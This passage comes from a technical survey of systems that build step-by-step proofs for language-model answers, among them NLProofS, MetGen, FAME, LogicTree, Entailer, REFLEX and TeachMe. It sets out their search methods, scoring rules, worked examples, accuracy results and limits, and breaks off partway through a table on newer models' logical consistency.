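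Yang and colleagues judged 100 steps from each of three systems by hand and found that 43% of EntailmentWriter's steps were valid, compared with 65% for a version of NLProofS that wrote one step at a time without search and 77% for the full system. Much of the improvement therefore came before the verifier was added. When they gave the verifier the reference proofs so that it always gave full marks to the steps in them, the share of trees that matched exactly rose by only 0.8 percentage points. Adding the correct steps to the candidates raised it by 29.2 points, which suggests that the system was limited mainly by the steps it proposed, since the verifier can only choose among those.

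In *METGEN*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried to generate better steps. Their system has modules for three kinds of inference: substituting one thing for another, joining two facts, and applying an if-then rule. Each module has a deductive form, which goes from two premises to a conclusion, and an abductive form, which goes from a conclusion and one premise to the missing premise. For example, given the conclusion "the mass of Earth causes gravity on Earth" and the premise "Earth is a kind of planet", the abductive form could produce "the mass of a planet causes gravity on that planet". The system can then try to prove this new statement from the remaining facts, so it works from both ends of the proof. A separate controller chooses which steps to try and which results to keep.

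Three students rated 100 steps from each system. They judged 70% of MetGen's steps valid, compared with 38% of EntailmentWriter's, and found that 2% of MetGen's steps relied on an unstated premise, compared with 17% of EntailmentWriter's. MetGen's 70% isn't directly comparable with the 77% for NLProofS, because the raters and samples were different. Working backwards seems to have contributed little, since removing the abductive modules lowered the share of trees matching the reference exactly only from 28% to 27% when the input included irrelevant facts. MetGen allows only two premises per step, while 26% of the human-written test trees have a step with more.

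All of these systems judge a step largely by how good it looks at the time. FAME, which Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Question Answering with Monte-Carlo Planning*, introduced, looks further ahead. At each point, its controller can retrieve more facts from a fixed collection, combine some premises, or stop. The planner tries out promising actions, scores the partial proofs they lead to, and passes those scores back to the earlier choices. To decide which action *a* to explore from a partial proof *s*, it picks the one with the highest value of

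*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* · *P*(*s*, *a*) · √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

*Q* is the action's estimated value from the planner's search so far, and *P* is the probability the controller assigned to it. *N*(*s*) counts all the actions tried from *s*, *N*(*s*, *a*) counts how many times *a* was tried there, and *c* is a constant. The second term is large for actions that have a high probability but have rarely been tried, and it shrinks each time the action is tried. The planner therefore explores at first and later concentrates on actions with high estimated values.

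With the same budget of 30 actions, this planning method answered 67.7% of EntailmentBank development questions correctly, against 64.2% for beam search and 59.1% for always taking the controller's highest-ranked action. Its advantage over beam search was larger on the harder questions (63.8% against 57.1%). On the test questions, FAME scored 67.1% and Entailer scored 53.1% with a model of the same size. That comparison is weaker evidence for planning, because FAME could retrieve from a collection that included facts the annotators had used in their trees, whereas Entailer had to generate its own facts.

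FAME scores a proof's validity by averaging the scores of its steps, so a proof with three steps at 0.95 and one at 0.15 gets 0.75. NLProofS's rule would give it 0.15. Averaging makes sense for comparing unfinished proofs, but it is a weakness when judging finished ones, because a proof with one invalid step doesn't support its conclusion.

### Prompted models and formal solvers

In 2022 and 2023, large general-purpose models produced worse proofs than these small fine-tuned ones. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-3 seven example proofs in its prompt, and it reproduced the reference tree for 12.3% of validation questions, compared with 37.1% for NLProofS. Hong and colleagues tested the December 2022 version of ChatGPT on 50 questions. It answered 92% correctly, but raters judged only 38.3% of its steps valid, compared with 66.0% for FAME.

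By 2025, prompting worked much better, at least on artificial puzzles. *LogicTree* (He and Roy, 2025) dropped the value model and replaced the trained selection, inference and halting models with prompts to a general model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, each containing a few examples. An ordinary program runs the search, following one line of reasoning until it fails and then backing up to try another. It chooses what to try first by how much the words in the facts and rules overlap with each other and with the hypothesis.

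LogicTree chooses a rule first and then looks for the facts it needs, which is much quicker than considering every combination. Suppose it starts from "Bob is young" and selects the rule that anyone young and round is kind. The rule also requires Bob to be round, so another prompt has the model look for that fact in a shared store, which holds the supplied facts and everything derived so far on any branch. If the fact is there, the system draws the conclusion. If not, it abandons the branch. It also abandons any branch that derives a fact already in the store, which would have ended the loop about cell walls after one repetition. If the search finds neither the hypothesis nor its contradiction, the system answers "Unknown".

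With GPT-4o, LogicTree's proof accuracy on ProofWriter was 97.0%, compared with 73.5% for chain of thought and 68.0% for a prompted form of selection-inference. These figures aren't directly comparable with Creswell and Shanahan's 88.1%, because the models and questions differ and He and Roy's test included hypotheses whose correct label was "Unknown". But they are consistent with the earlier results. Splitting up the steps was not enough to beat ordinary chain of thought, while a different tree-search method reached 91.0%. LogicTree with GPT-4o also beat o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, by an average of 7.6 percentage points across five sets of puzzles. Models have improved a lot since, so the advantage of an external search may well be smaller now.

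A prompted model can also write the whole tree at once, as EntailmentWriter did, and then get a chance to correct it. *ARCHE* (2025) uses this approach to extract the reasoning in the introductions of scientific papers. A language model writes a tree from the sentences and their sources, and an automated check sends faulty trees back for correction. In *Prove What You Can*, a single model also wrote the ordered lists of claims and had one chance to repair them. In both cases, the prompt and the check replace training on human-written trees, which was once required.

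Models can now be trained to write proofs without imitating human ones. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. In its method, Proof-R1, a single model writes labelled steps, each naming its premises, its conclusion and the logical rule that connects them. A formal solver checks each step, and later steps can't rely on a conclusion that fails the check. A step earns 0 if its format is wrong, 0.1 if the format is right but the conclusion doesn't follow, 0.3 if the conclusion follows but the step cites the wrong rule or makes no real progress, and 1 if it passes every check.

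The reward for a correct answer goes only to the steps that the answer depends on, so a valid but irrelevant step gets none of it. A program finds the relevant steps by tracing the cited premises back from the final conclusion to the supplied facts. This deals with both parts of the problem that Yang and colleagues described, and the model can see the question throughout. EntailmentWriter's proof about the cat would fail at its first step, because "the cat is nice" doesn't follow from the cow being nice, and each of the other two steps relies on the conclusion before it.

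Zhang and colleagues trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in this way and report higher answer accuracy on three sets of logic problems, including ProofWriter. These problems give every premise in both English and formal logic, which lets a solver check the steps. EntailmentBank's science facts come only in English, and many of its steps would fail a strict logical check.

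## Building a proof backward from a candidate answer: Entailer

Forward chaining needs a list of facts to begin with, and most questions come without one. For example, someone who asks whether a magnet will stick to a belt buckle is unlikely to say what buckles are made of. In backward chaining, the system starts with a candidate answer, looks for premises that would establish it, and then looks for premises that would establish those.

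Most earlier backward-search systems stopped when they reached a supplied fact. Entailer generates its own premises and stops at statements that its language model scores as very likely true. It can therefore attempt a question on any subject, but the statements where its proofs end are only as reliable as those scores.

### One model with three tasks

Entailer uses a single T5 model with 11 billion parameters, which Tafjord and colleagues trained to do three things. Their own example concerns a paperclip:

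| Task | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Generate premises | A paperclip is made of metal. | A paperclip is made of steel. Steel is a metal. |
| Score a statement | A paperclip is made of steel. | 0.995 |
| Score a step | The two premises above, with the conclusion that a paperclip is made of metal | 0.998 |

Both scores run from 0 to 1 and come from the probability that the model assigns to outputting the word "true" or "false". A statement's score is called its direct score because the model gives it without any argument. The model counts as believing a statement if its direct score is above 0.5. This is only a rough test of belief, since *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) found that the same model rejected the conclusion in 12–14% of the generated rules whose premises it accepted.

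The step score should ignore whether the premises are true, so a good scorer would give a high score to the step about the six-legged rabbit.

EntailmentBank supplied the good examples for training. Tafjord and colleagues split the trees for 1,313 of its questions into 4,175 single steps, treating every step as valid and all of the roughly 9,000 premises as true. The bad examples came from the proofs of wrong answers described earlier. Three crowdworkers labelled each proof, and three more labelled it if the first three reached no majority. Their labels covered 7,013 premises and 3,391 steps.

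These data contain almost no bad arguments for true conclusions. Nearly all the invalid steps argue for false conclusions, because they come from proofs of wrong answers. All the steps that argue for true conclusions come from EntailmentBank, where every step counts as valid. The model could therefore have learned to give a step a high score partly because its conclusion sounded true. The labels were also lenient. Weir and colleagues report that most of the crowdworkers' verdicts on steps were positive, and that many of the proofs they inspected contained redundant, irrelevant or fallacious arguments.

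During training, the model's input sometimes included the original question and answer, or a few background sentences of varying relevance. The background sentences let a user supply facts, although Tafjord and colleagues left them out of their tests. They also didn't train the model further on the two question sets they tested it on, OpenBookQA and QuaRTz.

Generating premises no longer requires a specially trained model. *InteGround* (2025) prompts a general language model with a few examples to generate a set of premises that can prove a given hypothesis.

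### How the search works

The full algorithm is in an appendix to the Entailer paper. To prove a hypothesis, the system does the following:

1. It gets the model's direct score for the hypothesis.
2. It generates *k* sets of premises that might entail the hypothesis, with some randomness so that the sets differ.
3. It scores every premise and every step, and discards any set in which one of these scores is below 0.5.
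4. It multiplies the scores in each remaining set and keeps the set with the highest product.
5. It runs the same procedure on each premise in that set, down to a maximum depth.
6. If the proof of a premise scores higher than the model's direct confidence in that premise, the system keeps the proof. Otherwise, it throws the proof away and the premise becomes a leaf.

The score of a proof is the product of its premises' scores and the score of the step that joins them:

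proof score = score(*p*₁) × score(*p*₂) × … × score(*p*ₙ) × score of the step

A leaf contributes its direct score, and a premise with its own proof contributes the score of that proof. The system repeats this for every answer option and picks the one with the highest proof score.

Direct confidence is the direct score or 1 minus the direct score, whichever is larger. For example, if a statement scores 0.1, the model is 90% confident that it is false. Every premise that reaches the fifth instruction has scored at least 0.5, so its direct confidence equals its direct score.

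Entailer always gives the root hypothesis at least one proof step, even if the model was more confident in it without a proof. The root also doesn't have to score at least 0.5, so an answer the model would otherwise have rejected can still be chosen if it has a good proof.

### A worked example

In an example from Tafjord and colleagues, Entailer gives an uncertain score to the claim that a suit of armor conducts electricity but high scores to two premises that would prove it. The numerical scores below, the further premises and the rival answer are invented to show the arithmetic.

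Suppose the hypothesis "a suit of armor conducts electricity" has a direct score of 0.62. Among the sets of premises that the model generates are these two:

- "A suit of armor is shiny" (0.93) and "shiny things conduct electricity" (0.31)
- "A suit of armor is made of metal" (0.97) and "metals conduct electricity" (0.90)

The system discards the set about shininess because 0.31 is below 0.5. If the step from the other two premises scores 0.96, the proof scores

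0.97 × 0.90 × 0.96 = 0.838

The system now tries to prove each premise. For "a suit of armor is made of metal", it generates two premises, that armor is made of steel and that steel is a metal, with a step score of 0.96. It can stop there, because the proof's score is the product of the step score and the premises' scores. None of these exceeds 1, so the product can't exceed 0.96, which is below the 0.97 that the original premise already has.

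"Metals conduct electricity" has more room for improvement. The model suggests that metals contain electrons that can move freely (0.98), and that materials with freely moving electrons conduct electricity (0.96). With a step score of 0.991, this proof scores 0.932, which beats 0.90, so the system keeps it. The score of the whole proof rises to

0.97 × 0.932 × 0.96 = 0.868

The finished tree looks like this:

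- A suit of armor conducts electricity. *(proof score 0.868)*
  - A suit of armor is made of metal. *(leaf, 0.97)*
  - Metals conduct electricity. *(direct score 0.90, proof score 0.932)*
    - Metals contain electrons that can move freely. *(leaf, 0.98)*
    - Materials with freely moving electrons conduct electricity. *(leaf, 0.96)*

Suppose a rival option is a wooden table. Its best proof uses the premises that a wooden table contains some water (0.75) and that things containing water conduct electricity (0.80), with a step score of 0.88. The product is 0.528, so Entailer answers that the suit of armor conducts electricity.

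### What the algorithm can't do

A deeper proof can strengthen a premise that the model weakly accepts, but not one that it rejects. If "metals conduct electricity" had a direct score of 0.55, the proof's score would start at 0.512, and the argument about electrons would still raise it to 0.868. If the direct score were 0.45, Entailer would discard the premise before looking for an argument, so it would never find the one about electrons, even though that argument would be just as good.

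This makes sense if the aim is to show what the model believes, since a proof that relied on a premise the model disbelieves would not be truthful in Entailer's sense. But it limits how much the system can learn from its own reasoning. People sometimes accept a surprising claim because it follows from things they already believe, whereas Entailer can do this only for the answer itself.

The search also commits early to one set of premises, chosen by their direct scores, and tries to prove only those. It never returns to a set that started with a lower product, even if that set's premises would be much easier to support. In the tests, Entailer considered at most six sets of premises for the root and only one for each statement further down.

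Multiplying scores also penalises long proofs. A proof with six leaves and four steps has ten scores, and if each is 0.95, the product is 0.60. A one-step proof with two premises and three scores of 0.90 gets 0.73, even though every part is less certain. If the scores were accurate probabilities and the errors were independent, this would be reasonable, because the product would be the probability that every part of the proof is correct. But the goal is to choose a true answer, and a true answer may need a longer argument than a false one.

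*NELLIE* (2022) describes a related system that searches for proofs in a collection of facts and scores each proof by its weakest part instead. The proof with ten scores of 0.95 would then get 0.95 and beat the shorter one. The choice of rule may matter less in practice than these examples suggest. Kassner and colleagues found that Entailer's raw scores tend to cluster near 0 or 1, and ten scores of 0.99 still multiply to 0.90. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) compared the product, minimum and mean in a different setting, where a small model solved problems step by step under the guidance of a separate scorer, and found only small differences in average accuracy.

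When most scores cluster close to 1, the choice between two plausible answers can also depend on differences in the third decimal place, which may not mean much. Kassner and colleagues had to rescale the scores before using them in their own system.

### Accuracy and running time

In its best configuration, with six candidate steps at the root and proofs up to three levels deep, Entailer answered 75.2% of 500 OpenBookQA questions correctly. The same model also scored 75.2% when it picked the option with the highest direct score, without using proofs. On 557 QuaRTz questions, it scored 75.4% with proofs and 74.1% without, a difference of about seven questions. Tafjord and colleagues do not consider the two methods' scores significantly different on either dataset.

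Another version of Entailer chose whichever answer had higher confidence, the proof-based one or the direct one. This version, described earlier, loses the guarantee of faithfulness because about 15% of its answers did not come from the best proof. Accuracy did not improve significantly, so there was little reason to give up the guarantee.

Tafjord and colleagues welcome the equal accuracy because users get proofs without losing correct answers, but it is little evidence of the proofs' quality. A system could "prove" every hypothesis by restating it in slightly different words and adding an obvious fact. The restatement would get about the same direct score as the hypothesis and the step would score close to 1, so the proof score would be close to the direct score. Such a system would match direct accuracy almost exactly while explaining nothing. Entailer sometimes produces proofs like this.

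Considering several candidate proofs seems to help a little. In *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems*, Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark (2022) used the same model in TeachMe, a system that stores corrections from users. Before it had any corrections, TeachMe tried a single one-step proof for each option and scored 72.6% on OpenBookQA and 73.6% on QuaRTz, slightly below direct answering on both. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues say a main cause of failure was the model's scoring, especially its tendency to accept invalid steps.

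The evidence that deeper proofs help is weaker. Tafjord and colleagues found no significant effect of depth on accuracy. *NELLIE* reports results for a reimplementation of Entailer in two sizes, tested on questions from EntailmentBank and WorldTree (percentage correct):

| Model size and questions | One step | Up to three levels |
|---|---|---|
| 11 billion parameters, EntailmentBank | 71.1 | 73.2 |
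| 11 billion parameters, WorldTree | 74.1 | 73.2 |
| 3 billion parameters, EntailmentBank | 64.9 | 48.7 |
| 3 billion parameters, WorldTree | 47.7 | 45.2 |

Deeper search raised one of the larger model's scores and lowered the other. It lowered the smaller model's score on EntailmentBank by 16 percentage points. This is probably because a deeper search is more likely to find a convincing-looking proof for a wrong answer, and a model that scores statements and steps poorly can't filter those proofs out. If so, backward chaining is only worth doing with a model that already scores them well.

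Entailer was also slow. On a graphics processor with 48 gigabytes of memory, a four-option question took about 80 seconds with one-step proofs and about 360 seconds with proofs up to three levels deep. With the deeper proofs, the 500 OpenBookQA questions would take about 50 hours.

These scores were modest even in 2022. Tafjord and colleagues cite 91.0% on OpenBookQA for PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model that was given worked examples in its prompt and combined the answers from several lines of reasoning. But they wanted to find out whether a model could support its answers with its own beliefs without becoming less accurate, so the fair comparison is with the same model answering directly.

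### Where Entailer went wrong

The two methods often disagreed despite their equal accuracy. In 51 of the 500 OpenBookQA questions, the direct answer was right and the proof-based answer was wrong. Since the overall scores were the same, proofs must have corrected a similar number of wrong direct answers. Tafjord and colleagues sorted the 51 failures by cause:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
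| False belief | 33% | Desert plants grow closer together, because deserts have little water and a shortage of water forces plants closer together to conserve it. |
| Faulty question | 20% | More than one option is right, or it is unclear whether "animal" includes humans. |
| Near-tautology | 20% | One premise almost repeats the hypothesis. |
| Plainly invalid step | 10% | New leaves begin to grow in fall, because old leaves begin to fall then and new leaves begin to grow. |
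| Treating one possible means as a requirement, or a similar backward inference | 9% | Cooking food requires building a fire, because cooking requires heating the food and fire can heat things. |
| Overlooked exception | 8% | Seeds are often found inside a strawberry, because they are often found inside fruits. |

The last four causes are reasoning errors, which together account for 47% of the failures. The step scorer should have caught most of them. The argument about cooking has the form "A implies B, and B is true, so A is true", which is a standard fallacy. The conclusion about new leaves drops the season from one premise and adds it back without support.

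The near-tautologies are harder to blame on the step scorer, because a conclusion does follow from a premise that nearly repeats it. Entailer has no rule against such premises, and the product of scores is higher when the restatement happens to get a high score. A user who saw such a proof would learn only that the model believed the answer.

In the desert plant example, the step is valid but one premise is wrong. A user could correct that premise, as with the claim about copper. TeachMe stores such corrections and adds them to the model's input when a related question comes up.

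The 51 failures include only questions that the model could answer correctly without a proof, so they are not a fair sample of Entailer's mistakes. At 75.2% accuracy, Entailer got about 124 of the 500 questions wrong, so the direct answer must also have been wrong in roughly 73 cases. False beliefs are probably more common in those cases, since a model that is wrong about the subject is likely to answer incorrectly with or without a proof.

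Proofs seem most useful when they replace one uncertain statement with several to which the model assigns high confidence, as with the suit of armor. They add little when the question asks for a single well-known fact. Tafjord and colleagues give the example that Jupiter is the largest planet in the Solar System, to which the model already assigns high confidence. Entailer can break this into the claims that the largest planet has the greatest mass and that Jupiter has the greatest mass, but neither is easier to judge than the original.

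### What human raters thought of the proofs

To evaluate Entailer's proofs, Tafjord and colleagues compared them with explanations from Macaw, an earlier question-answering system that can also write a few sentences in support of an answer. Six people rated 100 pairs of explanations without knowing that they came from different systems. They judged whether each explanation's conclusion clearly followed and whether its premises were correct, relevant and informative, then chose the explanation they preferred from each pair.

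Raters said the conclusion clearly followed in over 70% of Entailer's proofs, compared with 34% of Macaw's explanations. They judged about 90% of Entailer's premises correct and were unsure about nearly all the rest, marking only one incorrect. They preferred Entailer's explanation in 57% of pairs and Macaw's in 23%.

One pair of explanations shows where the difference comes from. Both systems answered that a penny could serve as an electrical conductor. Macaw explained only that metal is an electrical conductor, leaving the reader to infer that a penny is metal. Entailer wrote that a penny is made of copper and that copper is an electrical conductor.

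Other example proofs in the paper are less convincing. One question asks what plants are the source of, and the options are turkeys, tomatoes, cows and chickens. Entailer correctly chose tomatoes, and its proof was that plants are the source of food and tomatoes are a kind of food. But turkey is also a kind of food, so the same argument supports turkeys, a wrong option, equally well. The training data lacked examples like this, in which a bad argument leads to a true conclusion.

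The ratings are limited evidence because the sample had only 100 pairs and all six raters worked at the institute that built Entailer. Macaw was also fairly easy to beat on the main criterion, because Tafjord and colleagues trained Entailer to write premises that entail a conclusion and then filtered out steps that scored badly.

A more informative comparison would have been Entailer with its checks switched off. The checks remove premises and inferences that the model scores as false or invalid, so this comparison would help show how well those scores match human judgement. Tafjord and colleagues argue that it would be uninformative, because the checks remove false premises and bad inferences by definition. They say they confirmed the benefit by looking at a sample, but they give no figures.

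The raters also saw only explanations for correct answers. In real use, about a quarter of the answers would be wrong, and users would not know which. A proof helps them only if proofs of wrong answers look worse than proofs of right ones, and this study can't show whether they do.

Correct answers did not always come with good proofs either. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues examined 50 of the 74 OpenBookQA questions on which stored corrections had changed TeachMe's answer from wrong to right. In 12 of them, TeachMe had retrieved an irrelevant fact that shared words with the question, built an incoherent proof around it, and scored that proof highest.

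Weir and colleagues later tested Entailer's step scorer against their own, stricter labels, using one-step breakdowns written by GPT-4 and ChatGPT. Of the breakdowns that Entailer accepted, only 45% met their standard for science hypotheses and 33% for HotpotQA. Some of this disagreement arises because their standard also requires premises to be relevant and not redundant, which Tafjord and colleagues did not train the step scorer to check. For the science questions, premises also had to be true. Annotators did not judge truth for HotpotQA, so that requirement can't explain the low figure there, but HotpotQA questions are also further from the science that Entailer was trained on.

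The study's most important limitation is that raters saw only single-step proofs, while most of the proofs Entailer used to choose its answers had more than one level. On OpenBookQA, 162 of the chosen proofs had one level, 232 had two and 106 had three. On QuaRTz, 434 of 557 had more than one level. The study therefore doesn't show whether Entailer's multi-step proofs are sound.

As a rough calculation, if each step clearly followed 70% of the time, independently of the others, every step would clearly follow in 49% of two-step proofs and 34% of three-step proofs. The real figures could be better, because Entailer keeps a lower step only if it raises the score, or worse, because it picks the top step from up to six candidates but generates only one candidate for each step below. A multi-step proof can also fail in ways that a single step can't. For example, a word such as "food" or "sometimes"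 can change meaning between levels while each step looks fine on its own.

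## Testing whether the model believes its premises

Entailer counts a premise as one of the model's beliefs if the model answers "yes" when asked whether it is true. This test takes little compute and requires no access to the model's internal workings. But on a common philosophical account, an agent believes a statement *p* if it acts as if *p* were true, and answering a question is only one way of acting. Tafjord and colleagues mention but don't use a stricter test, in which the model must also answer "yes" to paraphrases and implications of *p*.

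### Objections to the one-question test

Kassner and colleagues describe a question asking whether a giraffe or a spider gives live birth. When asked about each animal separately, Entailer's model answered yes for both, with higher confidence for the spider. A model can also label both a statement and its negation as true. Both then count as beliefs, so the statement could appear in a proof of one answer and its negation in a proof of a rival answer, and both proofs would be truthful in Entailer's sense.

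The model's reply may also depend on how the question is worded, and then it is unclear which wording reveals what the model believes. In an extreme case, the reply carries no information. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a very small model (0.6 billion parameters) 1,200 arguments and asked whether each conclusion followed from its premises. In half the arguments, the conclusion did not follow because of a single change in meaning. The model said yes every time, and it nearly always said yes when the researchers negated the question.

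Requiring agreement with paraphrases and implications would rule out this model. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, include a similar requirement among four conditions for calling something inside a model a belief:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right on settled questions where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: it is close to logically consistent, and rewording a sentence doesn't change it.
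- Uniformity: it works in the same way across subjects.
- Use: the model's output depends on it.

All four criteria come in degrees, since people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either. Herrmann and Levinstein also warn that coherence alone is too weak, because a model that tracked what most Westerners believe rather than what is true could be just as coherent.

It is also difficult in practice to check whether a model accepts the implications of *p*, because someone has to decide what those implications are. If the model does this, a failed check could mean either that it doesn't believe *p* or only that it got an implication wrong.

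Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, avoided this by building a set of about eight verified "neighbour" questions around each fact, covering its prerequisites, its implications and related topics. Their score multiplies how often the model answers the main question correctly by the geometric mean of how often it answers the *m* neighbours correctly:

score = *p*(main) × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ)^(1/*m*)

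A model that always gets the main question right, but gets four neighbours right 100%, 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, scores 0.55.

The extra questions do seem to help predict how well a model's correct answers withstand misleading context. Xu and colleagues found 995 questions that Qwen3-30B, a 2025 open model, answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, accuracy fell to 33.8%. They then divided questions of this kind by neighbour score and showed the model a conversation in which its peers favoured a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 17.6% for the highest-scoring 35% of questions and by 28.8% for the lowest-scoring 35%. However, the score counts correct answers, so it can't detect firmly held false beliefs, which Entailer's notion of truthfulness also has to cover.

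### REFLEX: repairing a graph of beliefs

Tafjord and colleagues left contradictions for later work. Kassner and colleagues took them up in 2023 with REFLEX, which uses Entailer's model but puts all the answer options into one graph and keeps the statements that the model rejects. It works as follows:

1. It turns each answer option into a hypothesis and asks the model whether the hypothesis is true. The reply gives a true/false label and a confidence.
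2. It writes the negation of the hypothesis and adds a rule that exactly one of the two is true.
3. It generates premises for the hypothesis, adds a rule that the premises entail it, and has the model score that rule.
4. It repeats all this for the premises and the negations, up to five levels deep.
5. It adds two rules about the answer options: at least one must be true, which can't be broken, and at most one should be true, which can.
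6. It looks for the set of true/false labels with the lowest total cost. Changing a statement's label costs the model's confidence in that label, and breaking a rule costs the confidence in the rule.
7. It discards the rules that are still broken. What remains is consistent and supports the answer.

A MaxSAT solver handles the sixth instruction. MaxSAT, short for "maximum satisfiability", is the problem of satisfying as many weighted constraints as possible when they can't all hold. The solver takes less than a millisecond per question. Building the graph takes much longer, because a typical graph has hundreds of nodes and each call to the model takes about two seconds.

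Suppose the question is which animal feeds its young milk, a dolphin or a shark. The following graph is invented, and it leaves out most of the negations:

| | Statement | Model's label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Dolphins feed their young milk. | False | 0.55 |
| B | Sharks feed their young milk. | True | 0.60 |
| C | Dolphins are mammals. | True | 0.95 |
| D | Mammals feed their young milk. | True | 0.98 |
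| E | Sharks do not feed their young milk. | True | 0.80 |

The rule that C and D entail A has a confidence of 0.90. Breaking the rule that exactly one of B and E is true costs 1.00, and accepting both answers costs 0.95. The model's labels break the first two of these rules. Some possible repairs are:

| Repair | Cost of changed labels | Cost of broken rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0 | 0.90 + 1.00 | 1.90 |
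| Reject E | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.70 |
| Accept A | 0.55 | 1.00 + 0.95 | 2.50 |
| Accept A and reject B | 0.55 + 0.60 | 0 | 1.15 |

Rejecting only B would leave no answer, which isn't allowed. The last repair has the lowest penalty, so the system changes its answer from sharks to dolphins.

The method relies on the model being less confident in its mistakes than in the facts that contradict them. If the model had been 0.90 confident in its labels for both A and B, the correct repair would have carried a penalty of 1.80. The solver would instead have rejected E, which is true, and violated the correct rule about dolphins, because the penalty for doing so totals only 1.70.

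REFLEX computes these penalties from rescaled scores because raw scores cluster near 0 or 1. A raw statement score of *c* becomes e^(9(*c* − 1)), which turns 0.99 into 0.91 and 0.90 into 0.41. The formula for entailment rules is much steeper, turning 0.90 into about 0.03, so a rule needs a nearly perfect raw score to have much influence. Kassner and colleagues tuned these settings on EntailmentBank's development questions and kept them fixed for all tests.

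### Consistency rose, but accuracy barely changed

To measure consistency, Kassner and colleagues used the violation rate. Among the rules whose premises the system believes, it is the share whose conclusion the system doesn't believe:

violation rate = (rules with believed premises and a disbelieved conclusion) / (rules with believed premises)

Consistency is 1 minus this rate. If a model accepts the premises of 100 rules and rejects the conclusions of 13, its consistency is 87%. The table gives the results in percent:

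| Questions | Consistency, model alone | Consistency, REFLEX | Accuracy, model alone | Accuracy, REFLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0 | 96.1 | 79.4 | 79.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 88.2 | 95.9 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| QuaRTz | 85.7 | 96.6 | 80.2 | 80.0 |

The gain in consistency is less impressive than it looks, because the solver is designed to avoid breaking rules. Accuracy is an independent check, and removing contradictions evidently did little to improve it. On EntailmentBank, accuracy rose by only about two questions out of 339.

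The violation rate on entailment rules also fails to catch a model that labels every statement true. Such a model never rejects a conclusion, so its violation rate is zero. Negation rules do catch it, because it labels both a statement and its negation true. On the development questions, leaving out the negation rules lowered consistency from 96.1% to 90.4%, while leaving out the entailment rules lowered it to 93.8%.

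Kassner and colleagues looked at 50 EntailmentBank questions that REFLEX got wrong. In about 30% of them, the graph lacked an important rule. For example, REFLEX answered that a human can't survive the loss of a lung, because it never generated the rule that a person with two lungs can live without one of them. In another 30%, the model's confidence in a false belief, such as that water reservoirs always provide fresh water, was too high for the solver to overturn it.

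Bad rules accounted for about 10%. In one case, the model reasoned that some people don't mind not moving for an hour, that breathing is a kind of movement, and therefore that some people don't mind not breathing for an hour. Ambiguous statements caused another 10%. When asked which water source could *always* provide fresh water, REFLEX rejected mountain glaciers, the expected answer, because glaciers won't always exist. In the last 10% or so, more than one option was right. These faults don't necessarily cause a contradiction, so a consistency check can easily miss them.

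### Whose beliefs are they?

In one of the successful repairs, the model believed that heating ice makes it melt, that melting results in a puddle, and that these two facts entail that heating ice leaves a puddle. But it labeled the conclusion false. The solver changed that label to true, and REFLEX gave the right answer.

The model didn't change, so it would presumably still answer no if asked the same question again. By the one-question test, it doesn't believe the proof's conclusion. Kassner and colleagues say the explanation is faithful to the overall system, which includes the model, the graph and the solver, and make no claim about how the model reasons internally.

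That is enough for a user who sees only the overall system's answers. It would mislead a developer who wanted to use the same model elsewhere, because the repaired graph no longer shows the contradictions the developer needs to know about. The graph before repair is a better record of what the model believes.

The overall system's beliefs are also short-lived. REFLEX builds a new graph for every question, so it could conclude that sharks don't produce milk and then contradict this on the next question. Kassner and colleagues suggest keeping one graph across questions, or training the model on the repaired beliefs. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes work on both ideas. BeliefBank, a 2021 system, stores a model's answers, repairs them with a MaxSAT solver and uses them as context for later questions, but people had to write its rules by hand. LoCo-LMs, a 2025 method,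 makes the model itself more consistent by training it to give higher probability to beliefs that obey given logical rules.

### TeachMe: letting users correct the premises

Making a model's beliefs consistent can't correct a false belief that agrees with all the others. Someone has to supply the missing fact, so Dalvi Mishra and colleagues built TeachMe (2022), a system that stores users' corrections. When its answer is wrong, the user can mark a premise as false, add a missing fact or block a bad inference.

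For each new question, TeachMe retrieves up to five stored corrections that share words with the question. It adds them to the model's input and also forces the model to write one candidate proof beginning with each. The model still scores these proofs, so it can reject a correction it does not believe.

Dalvi Mishra and colleagues first simulated a user who supplied the main fact behind the right answer whenever TeachMe got a training question wrong. Accuracy on new questions rose from 72.6% to 77.0% on OpenBookQA and from 73.6% to 75.9% on QuaRTz, slightly above direct answering on both. But many of the new questions relied on the same facts as the training questions. The researchers created this overlap in QuaRTz by splitting the questions again, since the standard split avoids it. The gains show that TeachMe can reuse a fact in a different question, but not that corrections improve its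 knowledge more generally.

They also tried the system with eight colleagues, using 31 questions about five facts that TeachMe had struggled with. Each person corrected it on five questions, which took 19 minutes on average. Accuracy on the other 26 questions rose from 38% to 55%. Only 12% of the users' actions marked a fact as false, while 61% added a missing fact or told the system to use a new one, so the model seems to have lacked relevant knowledge more often than it relied on a false premise.

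Corrections sometimes caused new errors. One user taught TeachMe that animals can use magnetic patterns to navigate. When the system later retrieved this sentence for a question about which animal breathes with gills, its answer changed from salmon to penguins. Retrieval was also the main weakness in the simulation. In 54% of the failures that Dalvi Mishra and colleagues examined, the right fact was in the memory but the search didn't find it.

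### How consistent newer models are

Entailer's model dates from 2022. In April 2026, Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested five newer ones on 350 simple logic questions, each with four reworded versions. The table gives the percentage of original questions that each model got right without extra reasoning settings, and the percentage for which it got all five versions right:

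| Model | Original question | All five versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 |
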